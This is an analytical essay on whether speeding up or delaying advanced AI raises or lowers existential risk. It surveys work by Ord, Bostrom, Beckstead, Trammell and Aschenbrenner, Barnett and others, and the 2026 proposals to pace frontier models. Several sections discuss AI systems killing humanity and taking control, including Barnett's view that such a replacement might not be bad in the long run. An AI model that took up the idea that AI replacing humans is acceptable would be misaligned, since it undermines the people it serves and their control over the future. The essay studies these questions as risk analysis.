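His comparison assumes that future lives would be worth living, that each counts in full regardless of when it occurs or how many others there are, and that a surviving civilization will expand and last. The last assumption is the most speculative, but the conclusion needs only a much weaker version of it. If humanity lasts only 10,000 more years, one percentage point of survival probability is still worth about a century of delay.

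### What a discount rate does

Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a plateau that lasts practically for ever is worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years of it, because the later years count for almost nothing. Arriving a year sooner then makes the future about 3 per cent more valuable, however long humanity lasts. Arriving six months sooner adds about 1.5 per cent, more than the 1.1 per cent from the safety test. An ordinary discount rate therefore reverses the ranking of the two projects, provided life after advanced AI is so much better that the years before it hardly matter.

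Ord rejects discounting of this kind. Some of the usual reasons for it apply to money but not to happiness itself. People can invest a dollar they receive early, and a dollar means less to them later if they have grown richer. Another is pure impatience, but experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit. Moral philosophers mostly agree that a person's date of birth shouldn't affect how much that person matters. A 3 per cent annual rate is hard to defend except as a convenience, because it makes one life today outweigh more than two million lives five centuries from now.

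In the 2024 essay, Ord adds that impatience is a rather disreputable defence of progress. If faster progress brings the end closer, it benefits some people by harming those who would have lived last. A discount rate makes this look worthwhile only by giving those last people almost no weight. Forethought published the essay as a challenge to advocates of progress, and Ord counts himself as one of them.

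A better reason for giving later years less weight is that humanity may not survive to enjoy them. Ord would include this risk in the probabilities, but the effect can be much like discounting. If humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year for ever, its expected future is only 1,000 years long, and arriving a year sooner is worth about a thousandth of it. The enormous figures in favour of safety therefore depend on the yearly risk eventually becoming very low.

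### People who would die waiting

All of this counts people who don't exist yet. On the form of the *person-affecting* view that matters here, only the interests of people alive now count. Bostrom briefly considered this view in 2003 and thought that if advanced technology could greatly extend the lives of people now living, someone who held it would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

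Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this balance out. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly chance of dying is so low that at that rate people would live for 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody immediately, building it now rather than never raises life expectancy when

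(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

But "now or never" is an artificial choice, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. Averaged over the whole population, that loss is also 2 percentage points. The gains and losses from waiting nearly balance, and the best delay is about eight months.

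| Starting risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These delays, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are longest when safety work is slow but still reduces the risk substantially. Fast work is finished soon, while very slow work reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during a long wait. Even when waiting is worthwhile, the risk at launch can still be high. In the middle column, someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk and waits 9.4 years launches with a risk of about 19 per cent.

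The short delays in the table depend heavily on the constant death rate. At 2.5 per cent a year, 200 million of 8 billion people would die annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent. The average person may have 40 years left, but most people won't die until near the end of that time. At the lower death rate, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 6 per cent, not 19. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right delay is somewhat shorter than eleven years, but still much longer than the table suggests.

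Discounting future years makes existing people more careful in Bostrom's model. At 3 per cent, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. This happens because existing people take the risk to gain a distant future, which discounting makes less valuable. Discounting favours speed for Ord's long-lived humanity, because there the distant future is the reason for caution. It can also favour speed in Bostrom's model if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

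Bostrom then separates the time needed to develop the technology from any pause before full use. He assumes safety research will go fastest just after the technology exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and the starting risk is 20 per cent. If somebody could control both periods, the best plan would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as he puts it, getting the technology immediately and then pausing for about 16 months. The launch would then come 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

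The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simple model, if safety improves by a tenth a year, someone with ten years left to live would accept a risk of about 48 per cent, while someone with sixty years left would wait until the risk fell to 13 per cent. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours earlier dates, unless one thinks that years lived past about seventy add little to a life.

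The paper doesn't draw a policy from any of this. It leaves future generations for later work, and nobody can set the date directly. Real attempts to pause could go wrong in many ways, for example by driving the research into secret military programmes or by turning into a permanent ban.

### Do existing people want only long lives?

Several readers objected to the premise. In the discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. These wishes can matter even if only existing people count.

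Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two might roughly cancel. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he hadn't done. This is a large omission, because if most people would give up some of their own expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, including that preference could change the model's answer.

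Another critic said that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now if they had followed it. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and didn't hold it all things considered. He also thought governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A commenter on his side cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But the model assumes something closer to indifference to extinction, and none of this shows that people are indifferent to it.

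In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The model implies that he should be more impatient than most because he is 58, but he fears that the race towards superintelligence may kill him before he turns 65. Caring only about existing people is not a reason to favour speed if the danger is great enough and waiting would reduce it.

People who care about all future generations may also accept some risk to avoid delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole to take. On that view, the harm of waiting comes from the chance of extinction from other causes, not from ordinary deaths, so it is usually much smaller. Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks, and warned that spreading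 safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk.

### Can anyone predict the long-run effects?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that only short-term effects can be predicted with any reliability. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, so he doesn't believe anyone who claims to know what a delay in AI will do over billions of years. He gives weight instead to the people who would die during the delay, which doesn't require a person-affecting view.

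Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Counting lives supports both judgements. A one-year delay would result in at most 62 million additional deaths, and that many only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. A delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.8 percentage points per year. Barnett's examples are far above and far below that threshold, at 10 points and 0.1 points per year. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, which is a claim about how speed affects risk rather than about the value of an earlier arrival.

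Charlie Guthmann replied that nobody can plead ignorance about AI's harms and then treat its benefits as guaranteed. New drugs take many years to reach patients, and doctors already know much of what would keep people healthy. If cures arrive ten years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year, so slow drug trials are a weaker objection than they look. But if AI can prevent only half of all deaths, delay does half as much harm.

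Barnett also argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build their own civilization. He calls the second case a catastrophe of replacement, terrible for the eight billion people alive but not necessarily for the next billion years. Anyone who uses Bostrom's astronomical numbers to argue for delay must show that delay would lastingly improve the future, and not just postpone a transition to AI control that will happen anyway.

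A commenter named Denkenberger replied that this works only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, and said that was extremely unlikely. Barnett answered that preventing one takeover might only delay the eventual loss of human control. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but did not think it was certain.

The arithmetic supports Denkenberger on that point. Suppose a future under AI control is worth nothing, and preventing a takeover has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping humans in control for good. On a million-year plateau, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is still worth about ten years of earlier arrival.

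Two futures can differ enormously in value without anybody knowing which is better. If AI successors are as likely to do better than humans as to do worse, by similar amounts, the expected difference is zero, however long it lasts. Denkenberger notes that the vast majority of people expect a future under AI control to be worse, and anyone who weighs the long-run stakes against the lives lost to delay has to defend that expectation. The dispute doesn't arise for some AI catastrophes, because they would leave no AI successors. Toby Tremlett gave the example of people using AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI can maintain itself. The power stations would then fail and the machines would stop.

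## When does the speed of progress change the chance of catastrophe?

If humanity lasts a million years, reaching advanced AI a year early is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. This comparison assumes that the extra speed doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. If it changes that chance by even one in ten thousand, the change in risk matters a hundred times more than the year gained. Moving the date would then also change the direction of the long-run future, which is the main objection to treating the two separately.

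### State risk and transition risk

Several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, and every year there is some chance that an accident or a misjudgement starts a war. This is a *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, so fewer years in that condition mean less risk. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a step risk, comes from passing through a change. If the imaginary company's system has a dangerous fault, the world faces that danger once, when the company switches it on, whether that happens in 2029 or 2039. The date still matters indirectly, because people may be better prepared in 2039.

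Safe advanced AI might end many state risks. Bringing it forward by a year removes a year of those risks, but it also removes a year of preparation. Let *s* be the state risk avoided and *q* the transition risk added. The acceleration lowers total risk only if

*s* > *q*.

Suppose other dangers amount to 0.1 per cent a year, and AI arriving in 2040 would carry a 10 per cent risk. If arriving in 2039 raises that to 10.3 per cent, the world avoids 0.1 points of risk and takes on 0.3, so the earlier date is worse. If it raises the risk only to 10.05 per cent, the earlier date is better. (Strictly, *s* counts only if humanity survives the transition, which here takes a tenth off it.)

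The rule is simple bookkeeping. The disagreements are about the two numbers, which nobody has measured.

### Beckstead's estimate

In his 2015 blog post *Differential technological development*, Beckstead tried to estimate the numbers using a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that safely developed AI would make the remaining non-AI risk negligible.

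Each year of acceleration then removes 14/85, or about 0.16, percentage points of other risk. To cancel this gain, AI risk would have to rise from 5 per cent to about 5.16 per cent, a relative increase of 3.29 per cent.

Beckstead couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model how much AI risk would really rise. As an illustration, he supposed that 20 more years of research would halve the risk, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Losing one of those years would then add 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than the 0.16 points that acceleration removes, so under these assumptions acceleration makes the world slightly safer.

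He then varied the ratio of AI risk to all other risks.

| AI risk : all other risks | AI's share of the total | Rise in AI risk that cancels one year's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 11.76% of its value |
| 0.3 | 23% | 3.92% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.18% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.39% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.12% |

In the illustration, a lost year of research raises AI risk by 2.5 per cent of its value. Acceleration is then safer when the ratio of AI risk to all other extinction risk is 0.1 or 0.3, and more dangerous when it is 1 or above. The result reverses when AI accounts for about 32 per cent of all extinction risk. AI's share in the survey was 26 per cent, so a somewhat larger share would have made acceleration more dangerous. Brian Tomasik commented under the post that he would put the ratio near 10. At that ratio, acceleration is safer only if a lost year of research raises AI risk by less than about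 one part in 850.

More recent estimates are unfavourable to speeding up AI. In February 2025, the mean estimate on Metaculus, a site that aggregates forecasts, was a 9 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put existential risk over the next century at about one in six, with AI contributing one in ten, or 60 per cent of the total. Applying that share to the Metaculus figure is crude, since the two define catastrophe differently, but it gives 5.4 percentage points for AI and 3.6 for everything else. Spread over 75 years, the other risks come to 0.048 points a year, which is the risk avoided if AI arrives a year sooner. A relative rise of 0.9 per cent in AI risk would cancel that gain. If 20 years of research still halves AI risk, losing a year of it adds 0.135 points, nearly three times the risk avoided.

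Beckstead listed many reasons to distrust the model. Dangers from future technology are probably small now and larger later, and the risk that acceleration removes depends on which dangers come first. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, getting AI a year sooner doesn't change the manufacturing risk, because AI would have arrived first anyway. For people who expect advanced AI within a few years, the relevant *s* is the danger in those few years, and an average over the century may greatly overstate it. The tournament estimates for engineered pandemics are also well below Beckstead's 0.16 per cent a year, at no more than 0.023 per cent a year once such pandemics are possible.

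The effect of preparation is just as uncertain. Early work could have diminishing returns, or researchers might achieve much more once they can study systems close to the dangerous ones. The survey's 5 per cent estimate must already reflect assumptions about the arrival date and the amount of preparation. The model does not account for those assumptions, and it leaves out every outcome except extinction.

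And AI may not remove the other risks. Beckstead thought biological weapons might become much less dangerous, while nuclear weapons could remain very destructive. Tomasik added that more powerful narrow AI, the kind that does particular tasks well, may allow smaller groups of people to do more damage. If so, AI progress makes some of the years before superhuman AI more dangerous and is partly responsible for *s*, which it was supposed to reduce.

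### Why faster growth might be safer

Another post, published by GiveWell, defends faster development in general. Progress may let somebody design a dangerous synthetic pandemic sooner, but it also brings forward the technology and wealth needed to deal with one. Faster progress shortens the time between a danger and its remedy, even for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which the post describes as a large share of the total.

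The post allows an exception when people have clearly identified a risk before the technology exists and are already carrying out a promising plan to avert it. Slower development could then be safer while they carry out the plan. The post reports finding no compelling examples. AI is the obvious candidate because people identified the risk decades in advance, but it is much less clear whether anyone has a promising plan.

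Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned the argument about gaps into an economic model. In its simplest version, the danger per year depends only on the world's level of technology, and technology keeps advancing. Total risk is then the sum, over every level, of

(danger per year at that level) × (years spent at that level).

If this sum is *X*, the chance of surviving for ever is e⁻ˣ. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the danger per year at that level, so it can't increase the total. This holds even if the next decade's technology is more dangerous than today's, because the world has to pass through it anyway. If the danger never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't raise the risk. Stopping progress also makes catastrophe certain in this version,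 since even a small constant danger adds up to an infinite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might drop, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

The result depends on the assumption that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. In a counterexample from the paper, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Suppose the danger per year is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, total risk over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. If parliaments and courts kept their usual pace while AI sped up, the world would be closer to the counterexample than to the simple model.

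### Wealth and safety policy

In the model's second version, a planner can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The danger per year is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep. If policy doesn't change, better technology always increases the danger. But β is larger than α, so people could reduce the danger by keeping their consumption steady and spending all their new wealth on safety.

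While people are poor, the planner accepts new dangers because extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they would be protecting isn't yet very good. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. The danger therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. The danger falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption declines steeply. In the model, this means the parameter γ must be greater than 1. They use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

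Acceleration helps here in two ways. The world sooner reaches the level of wealth at which people will pay for safety, and the prospect of a better future makes today's planner more careful.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, and this risk begins to fall around 2049. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. If all technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 1.1 per cent.

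That is a small gain from a decade of progress by the whole world. The imaginary company's safety test raised the chance of survival by the same proportion. The simulated danger declines slowly after its peak, eventually by only 0.4 per cent a year, and at that rate it takes more than 170 years to halve. Most of the remaining risk comes from that long decline.

### When development itself is the danger

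Both versions so far treat danger as a state risk. In the third, danger can come from developing new technology, so the danger per year depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without any policy response, total risk is proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1, so doubling the speed multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ − 1).

- If ζ is 1, the danger per year doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is the same. Each experiment carries its own risk regardless of what else is going on. This is Christiano's uniform advance.
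- If ζ is 2, the danger per year quadruples and the total doubles. Experiments are more dangerous when they happen together.
- If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 29 per cent.

Faster progress can be safer when a planner responds well to risk. Once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β and γ both equal to 2, the planner's response raises the threshold from 1 to 3. Part of the reason is that some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases covers every laboratory operating that year, so it is cheaper per experiment when there are more experiments. Protective equipment doesn't offer the same saving, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the advantage and that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

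For AI, ζ is plausibly above 1. When a company releases a new model every six weeks instead of every six months, researchers have less time to find out what went wrong with one model before the next is in use. No one has estimated how far above 1 ζ might be.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) looks for the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth can be safer only up to a point. The safest rate is still above zero if there is any state risk, and according to the abstract it "may easily be high".

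### Does the model apply to AI?

In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give three conditions under which the model implies that even somebody who cares only about reducing total risk should want faster AI. The conditions are that AI will soon speed up technology across the board, that danger depends mainly on the state of technology or rises at most slightly more than proportionally with the pace of development, and that policymakers trade consumption against safety optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

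The condition about policymakers has drawn the most criticism. In a comment quoted under Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the draft treats policy as one global decision that maximises everybody's utility. In practice, rival governments and companies each get most of the benefit from their own speed and bear only part of the danger, so growing richer may not make any of them careful enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who discount the future.

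The present model addresses some of the other objections to earlier drafts. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper Harris (2023) describes in *Summary*, objected that an earlier draft tied risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Risk now depends on technology directly. *Book Review* argued that the result holds mostly for static risks and less for transition risks, and *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* asked what would change if risk depended on the rate of technological change. In the version with ζ, this dependence could change the sign of the effect.

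The model is a good argument against stopping all technology permanently, which few people propose. It is a weaker argument for speeding up AI in particular, because it would require faster AI to speed up safety policy too.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on slower growth

Yudkowsky reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. He thought economic growth would be excellent if the future held steady technological progress, but he expected the outcome to depend on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. Friendly AI seemed to need more mathematical insight and more work that had to be done in sequence, while builders of unfriendly AI could divide up the work and rely more on computing power. He therefore thought a faster economy would help the unfriendly side more, and he preferred worlds in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to worlds in which it was due in 2035.

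He was asking whether a good person should seize or avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He wasn't proposing to slow it down, which he thought would have tiny effects and could be risky. He had considered collecting his ideas for improving economic growth into a post, but was somewhat reluctant to promote ideas that would make everyone worse off if they worked.

Christiano replied in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that the argument depended on a long list of claims. He gave each claim at most an even chance of being true, and put the chance that all of them were true at less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event, even a moon landing, look impossible by breaking it into enough steps and leaving out the other routes to it.

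Yudkowsky has a point about the method, and his conclusion doesn't depend on every item on the list. Beckstead's table shows that for *q* to exceed *s*, AI has to be a large enough share of the risk, and preparation has to benefit enough from extra time. AI doesn't have to be nearly all of the risk or arrive in any particular way.

Christiano's other objection is harder to answer. He expected better education and public discussion to improve decisions about AI in many small ways, such as making someone more likely to delay running a dangerous system. Wars and social collapse would distract people and make them less careful. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would produce any of this, since it seemed only to bring the same decision sooner, leaving less time to develop deep theories. Christiano fell back on his point that growth speeds up technology more than it speeds up wars.

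Other commenters worried about what a poorer world would be like. One wanted advanced AI to arrive in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and thought that slow enough growth would make people bitter and cutthroat. Another expected voters in a slump to accept more technological risk to get growth back, and to listen less to people who worry about AI. These effects could make *q* negative, meaning that a more prosperous route to the same technology is also safer. But they concern growth in the whole economy, and a government could slow only AI research without causing a slump.

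### Later, more gradual, or in a different order

"Slower" is ambiguous in all of these arguments. The title of a 2021 EA Forum post by Michael Aird distinguishes three meanings: ordering, gradualness and distance from now.

Suppose an AI system matching human researchers will arrive in 2029, one far beyond them in 2030, and a reliable safety test in 2031. If all three are delayed by five years, the test still comes last. If only the far more capable system is delayed, to 2035, the change is more gradual, and researchers have six years instead of one to learn from the earlier system. If a laboratory finishes the test in 2028, it comes before both systems, which still arrive in 2029 and 2030.

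Delaying AI, making progress more gradual, and changing the order of developments affect different parts of the risk. Delay gives state risks longer to accumulate, and gives legislatures and social movements longer to prepare. The parameter ζ concerns how gradual progress is. Changing the order directly affects the transition, because it determines what people have available when they go through it. Beckstead's calculation concerns delay, so it can be correct about a delay of one year and still tell us little about the effect of slower progress from one system to the next.

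A policy that delays AI progress can also make it more abrupt. A five-year ban on training large models would postpone them, but if factories kept making chips during the ban, capabilities might increase more suddenly when it ended because more chips would be available.

Speed also affects who leads. Suppose a cautious company will finish the first superhuman system in January 2029 with an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival will finish in July 2029 with a 14 per cent risk. If the cautious company takes an extra year to cut its risk to 6 per cent, the rival finishes first. The first system then arrives six months later, but the risk rises from 8 per cent to 14 per cent. If the rival also agreed to wait a year, the risk would fall to 6 per cent. This assumes that whoever finishes first determines the outcome, which may be wrong, but the same problem arises in a milder form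 whenever the leader has more influence than the others.

Beckstead left this out of his model and named it as a limitation. He also thought that people were more likely to put safety first in the fairly stable and peaceful world of 2015 than they might be later, which favoured an earlier date. The same argument favours a later date for someone who expects international tension to ease.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

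In late 2026 the companies building the most advanced AI were themselves treating speed as a cause of risk. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of the *perplexity* of the company's models after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

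Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on such measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, who considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently, and a limit on computing power would not account for that.

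In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The proposal sets an order but no date, so it wouldn't delay anything if the safeguards came quickly.

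On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit". His main concern was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without human involvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The postponement puts more powerful AI further off. The waiting period is meant to make progress more gradual, though two weeks is a short time to study a new system.

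Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system of pacing would need to mitigate. Perplexity is measured at the end of pretraining, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without the improvement appearing in the measure.

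Limits also depend on rivals accepting them. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out, if it hasn't already, that pacing AI is difficult and that getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it is even harder.

A short delay can lower total risk even if it makes AI only slightly safer. At the 0.1 per cent a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today's risk of catastrophe, waiting six weeks adds only about one chance in 8,700, even if Anthropic's postponement delays advanced AI everywhere by the full six weeks. If better security and alignment reduce the danger from AI by more than that, total risk falls, provided a less careful developer doesn't take the lead in the meantime.

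## How far can one project or one researcher move the date?

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model won't necessarily delay advanced AI by six weeks, because its rivals keep working. Likewise, a discovery that puts one laboratory six weeks ahead might bring advanced AI six weeks closer or only a few hours closer, depending on what everyone else would have done without it.

People estimating how far a project moved the date usually start with the share of the field's progress that the work supplied. They then have to allow for how soon others would have done the same thing, and for diminishing returns, because people working at once duplicate one another's results and compete for the same chips. They also have to include indirect effects, such as investors putting more money into AI after seeing an impressive product. RLHF is one of the few cases in which people have argued about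 numbers.

### Christiano's few days

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In early 2023 he defended that work against critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. He guessed in a footnote that his work on RLHF and early language models had probably put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He also guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during 2017–2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called these estimates wild guesses.

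He showed no calculation, but a simple one fits his estimate. If someone makes the whole field 0.3 per cent faster for four years, the field gains 0.003 × 4 years, or about 4.4 days. The gain is about a day and a half at 0.1 per cent and about a week at 0.5 per cent.

This assumes that everything later in the field also happens 4.4 days earlier, which may be wrong because the field has grown so much. Suppose the field does ten times as much work per year just before advanced AI arrives as it did in 2018. If Christiano's work only saved later researchers from doing the same work themselves, it saved them less than half a day. It would save the full 4.4 days only if it also had the indirect effect of starting the field's growth earlier, for instance because investors saw good results sooner.

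Christiano thought even a few days mattered. A shift of that size is a lot for one person, and roughly eighty times the 53 minutes that the average project gained in the earlier worked example. But he thought the harm was minor if ChatGPT had made the world notice AI a week sooner, because people were doing so little per week in 2018 to reduce the risks.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the estimate missed most of the effect. He regarded RLHF as roughly the only difference between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Habryka guessed that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He raised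 his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

Christiano thought people were responding mainly to a free, convenient chat window and an underlying model that had improved a good deal since GPT-3. He thought supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good example dialogues, would have produced nearly the same excitement. If so, most of the $10 billion would have come even without RLHF.

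In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence for Habryka's view, because nobody outside the companies could tell whether the bad behavior came from a lack of RLHF or from poor training.

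### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year.

He gave no formula for this either, and said the answer depended on details such as how fast investment was already growing and how steeply returns diminish. A rough version is

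days gained ≈ 365 × *D* × *i* × λ,

where *D* is the number of years the extra money lasts, *i* is the proportional increase in investment, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds. If λ is 1, then 1 per cent more money makes progress 1 per cent faster. If λ is 0.5, the same money makes progress only half a per cent faster, which is how diminishing returns enter the estimate. With λ at 0.5 and the money lasting two years, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent gains 7 to 18 days, close to Christiano's range.

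The result depends heavily on what counts as AI investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high and guessed that the major companies could use only about $50 billion in 2023. If all $10 billion went to those companies, the increase was 20 per cent, and the same formula gives a shift of 73 days.

Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly toward advanced AI than most AI spending does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies.

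| What is removed from history | How much later advanced AI would arrive | Whose guess |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | a few days | Christiano |
| 2–5% of AI investment | one to two weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | one to four weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |

Every figure in the table is a guess, including the investment totals behind it. The two guesses about ChatGPT, four weeks and eight weeks, differ only by a factor of two, which is less than the tone of the argument suggests. Guesses about whole organisations are much higher. One forum writer thought that without OpenAI, systems like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later, but said this was a rough estimate. Even if it is right, OpenAI may not have moved the date of advanced AI by the same amount.

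*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with the group's earlier projection. A steady trend fits Christiano's view that fundamentals matter more than single products. But GPT-4 came out a few months after ChatGPT, so the trend can't show what spending would have been without ChatGPT.

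### Credits that add up to too much

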